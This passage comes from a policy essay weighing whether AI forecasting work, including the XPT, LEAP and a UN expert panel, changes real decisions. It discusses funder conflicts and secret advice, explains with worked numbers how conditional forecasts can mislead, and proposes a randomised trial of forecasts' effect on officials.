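The example is still weaker than it first appears. Open Philanthropy also cited researchers' criticisms of existing tests and its own informal discussions with them, so it might have launched the programme without the XPT. Rosenberg claims only that the tournament "partially inspired" it. Open Philanthropy was also the institute's main known funder, and the institute's Ezra Karger commented on a draft of the call for proposals. A grant-maker this close to the forecasters is much easier for them to influence than a finance ministry. Some of the programme's money also went back into forecasting. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus forecasting tournaments* describes a $532,400 grant for contests between AI systems and people.

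Abramovitch could also reply that new tests are only a means to an end. To meet his standard, someone would have to show that the tests led to better decisions about AI, and that the XPT made those decisions more likely.

### Advice that nobody can check

Most of the influence Rosenberg claims is private, because neither a company nor a security agency would discuss its plans with an adviser who might publish them. The institute has shown details to its funders and had them assess the value of the work. The funders can judge it better than the public can, but they have an interest in believing they spent their money well.

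Because of the secrecy, outsiders also can't judge whether the influence was good. One critic told Rosenberg that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made AI companies' safety policies worse. Rosenberg answered that the work had mostly concerned AI-assisted biological and cyber threats, on which superforecasters and experts tend to agree. That reasonably answers the critic's worry, but outsiders still can't tell whether the advice made any policy stricter or looser.

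Another participant in the debate wrote that AI companies pay the institute for forecasts used in safety planning. Rosenberg mentions "focused partnerships" but doesn't say who pays for them. If the companies do pay, the institute is advising them on AI risks while telling the public how serious experts think those risks are. It could do both honestly, but readers would want to know about the payments.

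An aggregator has authority because outsiders can inspect its questions, methods and results, and secret successes can't add to that. It could accept confidential work on stricter terms:

- It names the client and the fee immediately.
- It publishes the questions and forecasts after a fixed period, such as two years.
- An auditor with no ties to the funder reads the confidential files and reports whether the advice changed a decision.

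Some clients would refuse. They could hire a consultancy instead, which doesn't need the public to trust it as a neutral source on expert opinion.

### What governments have done with the results

Expert surveys reach governments partly through the International AI Safety Report, which Rosenberg lists among the major reports that cite his institute. A citation there puts the research in front of officials, but it shows only that the report's writers read it. The 2026 edition gives no probabilities for its scenarios, so officials can't learn from them which one forecasters consider most likely.

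The UN's panel reaches governments more directly. It presented its findings to them at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Many governments probably need the help. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* notes the panel's finding that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) adds that the evidence governments do have often conflicts and may not reflect local conditions.

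The panel's report got a friendly but vague reception. At its launch, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. In Geneva he named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities, and participants stressed collaboration based on science. The summary of the meeting by IISD (2026), a sustainable development think tank, mentions no decision based on the panel's findings. This is weak evidence of failure, because the report came out only five days before the meeting. At the next dialogue, in May 2027, the UN could ask each government to name a finding it has acted on and say what it would have done otherwise.

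In the past, organisations have often failed to adopt or keep forecasting methods that improved accuracy. Philip Tetlock's team won a four-year competition run by American intelligence, with forecasts about 34% more accurate than those of a prediction market for analysts with access to classified information. According to Paal's *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making*, American intelligence nevertheless did not adopt the methods. Cost alone is unlikely to explain this, since a three-year tournament by Norway's defence research institute cost less than half of one researcher's annual work. Google, Microsoft and other organisations tried internal prediction markets, which often improved accuracy, but most later stopped using them.

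The founder of two forecasting companies, with more than 150 clients between them, gave a similar account in the 2026 debate. He wrote that clients left because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. He has a commercial reason to blame the clients, but his account fits the wider pattern. Managers may dislike even an accurate forecast if it shows they were wrong or takes a decision away from them.

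### Which result helps with which decision?

Decision-makers sometimes ignore a forecast because it answers the wrong question. Paal describes what Tetlock calls the trade-off between rigour and relevance, in which questions precise enough to score are often far removed from what a decision-maker needs to know. An aggregator can reduce this problem by tailoring its output to the decision.

A forecast date helps someone decide when to start. Suppose a government needs six years to build a laboratory for testing AI and wants it ready before the chance of AGI reaches 20%. LEAP's median answers imply that the chance will reach 20% in 2039, so work should begin by 2033. The date doesn't show whether the laboratory would reduce risk.

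A conditional forecast helps with that question by estimating the risk with and without a given safeguard. Rosenberg thinks these forecasts are often the most useful ones for decision-makers, and that prediction markets have no good way to collect them. To take an invented example, suppose a government is considering compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. If the screening would cost $1 billion over five years and an epidemic would cost $500 billion, screening is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of an epidemic by more than 0.2 percentage points.

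Suppose AI experts expect screening to lower the chance from 2% to 1.2%, while superforecasters expect a fall from 0.2% to 0.12%. Only the experts' forecast supports screening, so officials have to decide whom to believe. If screening cost only $300 million, the threshold would be a fall of 0.06 points. Both forecasts would then support screening, and officials could act without settling the disagreement.

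Small gains in accuracy often don't matter. A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, wrote in the debate that no important institution he knew of could usefully respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one. The difference matters only if the threshold for acting falls between the two numbers.

Conditional forecasts can mislead if the question is badly worded. Governments are more likely to adopt a safeguard when the danger is greater. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out to help attackers a lot or only a little:

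| How much AI helps attackers | Chance that the government adopts screening | Risk of an epidemic without screening | Risk with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 80% | 4% | 2% |
| A little | 20% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Screening halves the risk whether or not AI helps attackers a lot. But a forecaster who learns only that the government has adopted screening should put an 80% chance on AI helping attackers a lot, which makes the risk about 1.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.2%). If the government hasn't adopted it, the risk is about 1.1%. An accurate forecaster would therefore give a higher risk with screening than without it, and a careless reader would conclude that screening makes epidemics more likely. To avoid this, the aggregator could ask forecasters to imagine that the government decides by tossing a coin.

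A map of disagreements helps people decide what to find out next because it shows which questions divide the experts and which answers would change their minds, as in Open Philanthropy's grant programme. It is less useful to a minister who is about to vote on a law, unless it shows that both sides support the law.

### How to test whether forecasts change decisions

Some forecasting projects don't aim to influence decisions directly. An organiser of the 2025 and 2026 AI forecasting surveys said they are meant to show how fast AI is moving compared with people's expectations, and to identify who predicts it best. The organiser was commenting on a copy of Abramovitch's essay, *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. It would be unfair to judge these surveys by changes in government policy, but an aggregator that asks for money to inform governments should be willing to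 test whether it actually informs them.

A randomised trial would be the best test. A researcher involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of the results of social science studies, knew of no trial of how forecasts affect decisions, but was working on one. A trial for AI policy could have four steps:

1. Officials read about a realistic decision, such as how to divide £10 million between testing AI models and screening DNA orders.
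2. They record their estimates of the risks, their choice, and what forecast would make them choose differently.
3. A random half receive expert forecasts with reasons. The others receive a briefing of the same length without forecasts.
4. Everyone records their estimates and choice again, and the researchers check six months later what they did in their real jobs.

The second group, which doesn't see the forecasts, is necessary because people sometimes change their minds just by thinking again. If 30% of the officials who see forecasts change their choice, and 20% of the others do, the forecasts account for only ten of those 30 percentage points. The trial would need about 290 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Few governments have that many people working on AI. If the forecasts raised the share of officials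 who change their choice from 20% to 40%, about 80 in each group would be enough.

A smaller trial could give each official several decisions and randomly assign forecasts to some of them. Sixty officials making ten decisions each would provide 600 decisions, though these would be less informative than decisions by 600 different people.

Changing a decision doesn't necessarily improve it, so the trial should include some questions that resolve within months. If an official moves from 20% to 60% and the event happens, their Brier score improves from 0.64 to 0.16. For longer-range questions, researchers could check whether officials followed the rules they had set. An official who promised to fund screening if it cut the risk by 0.2 points, but refuses after seeing a forecast of a 0.8-point cut, may have good reasons, but a more accurate forecast probably wouldn't have changed the decision.

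An exercise would probably exaggerate the effect of forecasts, because officials wouldn't have to defend their choices to a minister or a newspaper. So an agency could also keep a log of real decisions. Officials would write down what they planned to do before opening a forecast, and afterwards record what they did and why. The agency could publish the log two years later, with secret details removed. If the plans hardly ever changed, the agency would have a good reason to stop paying for the forecasts.
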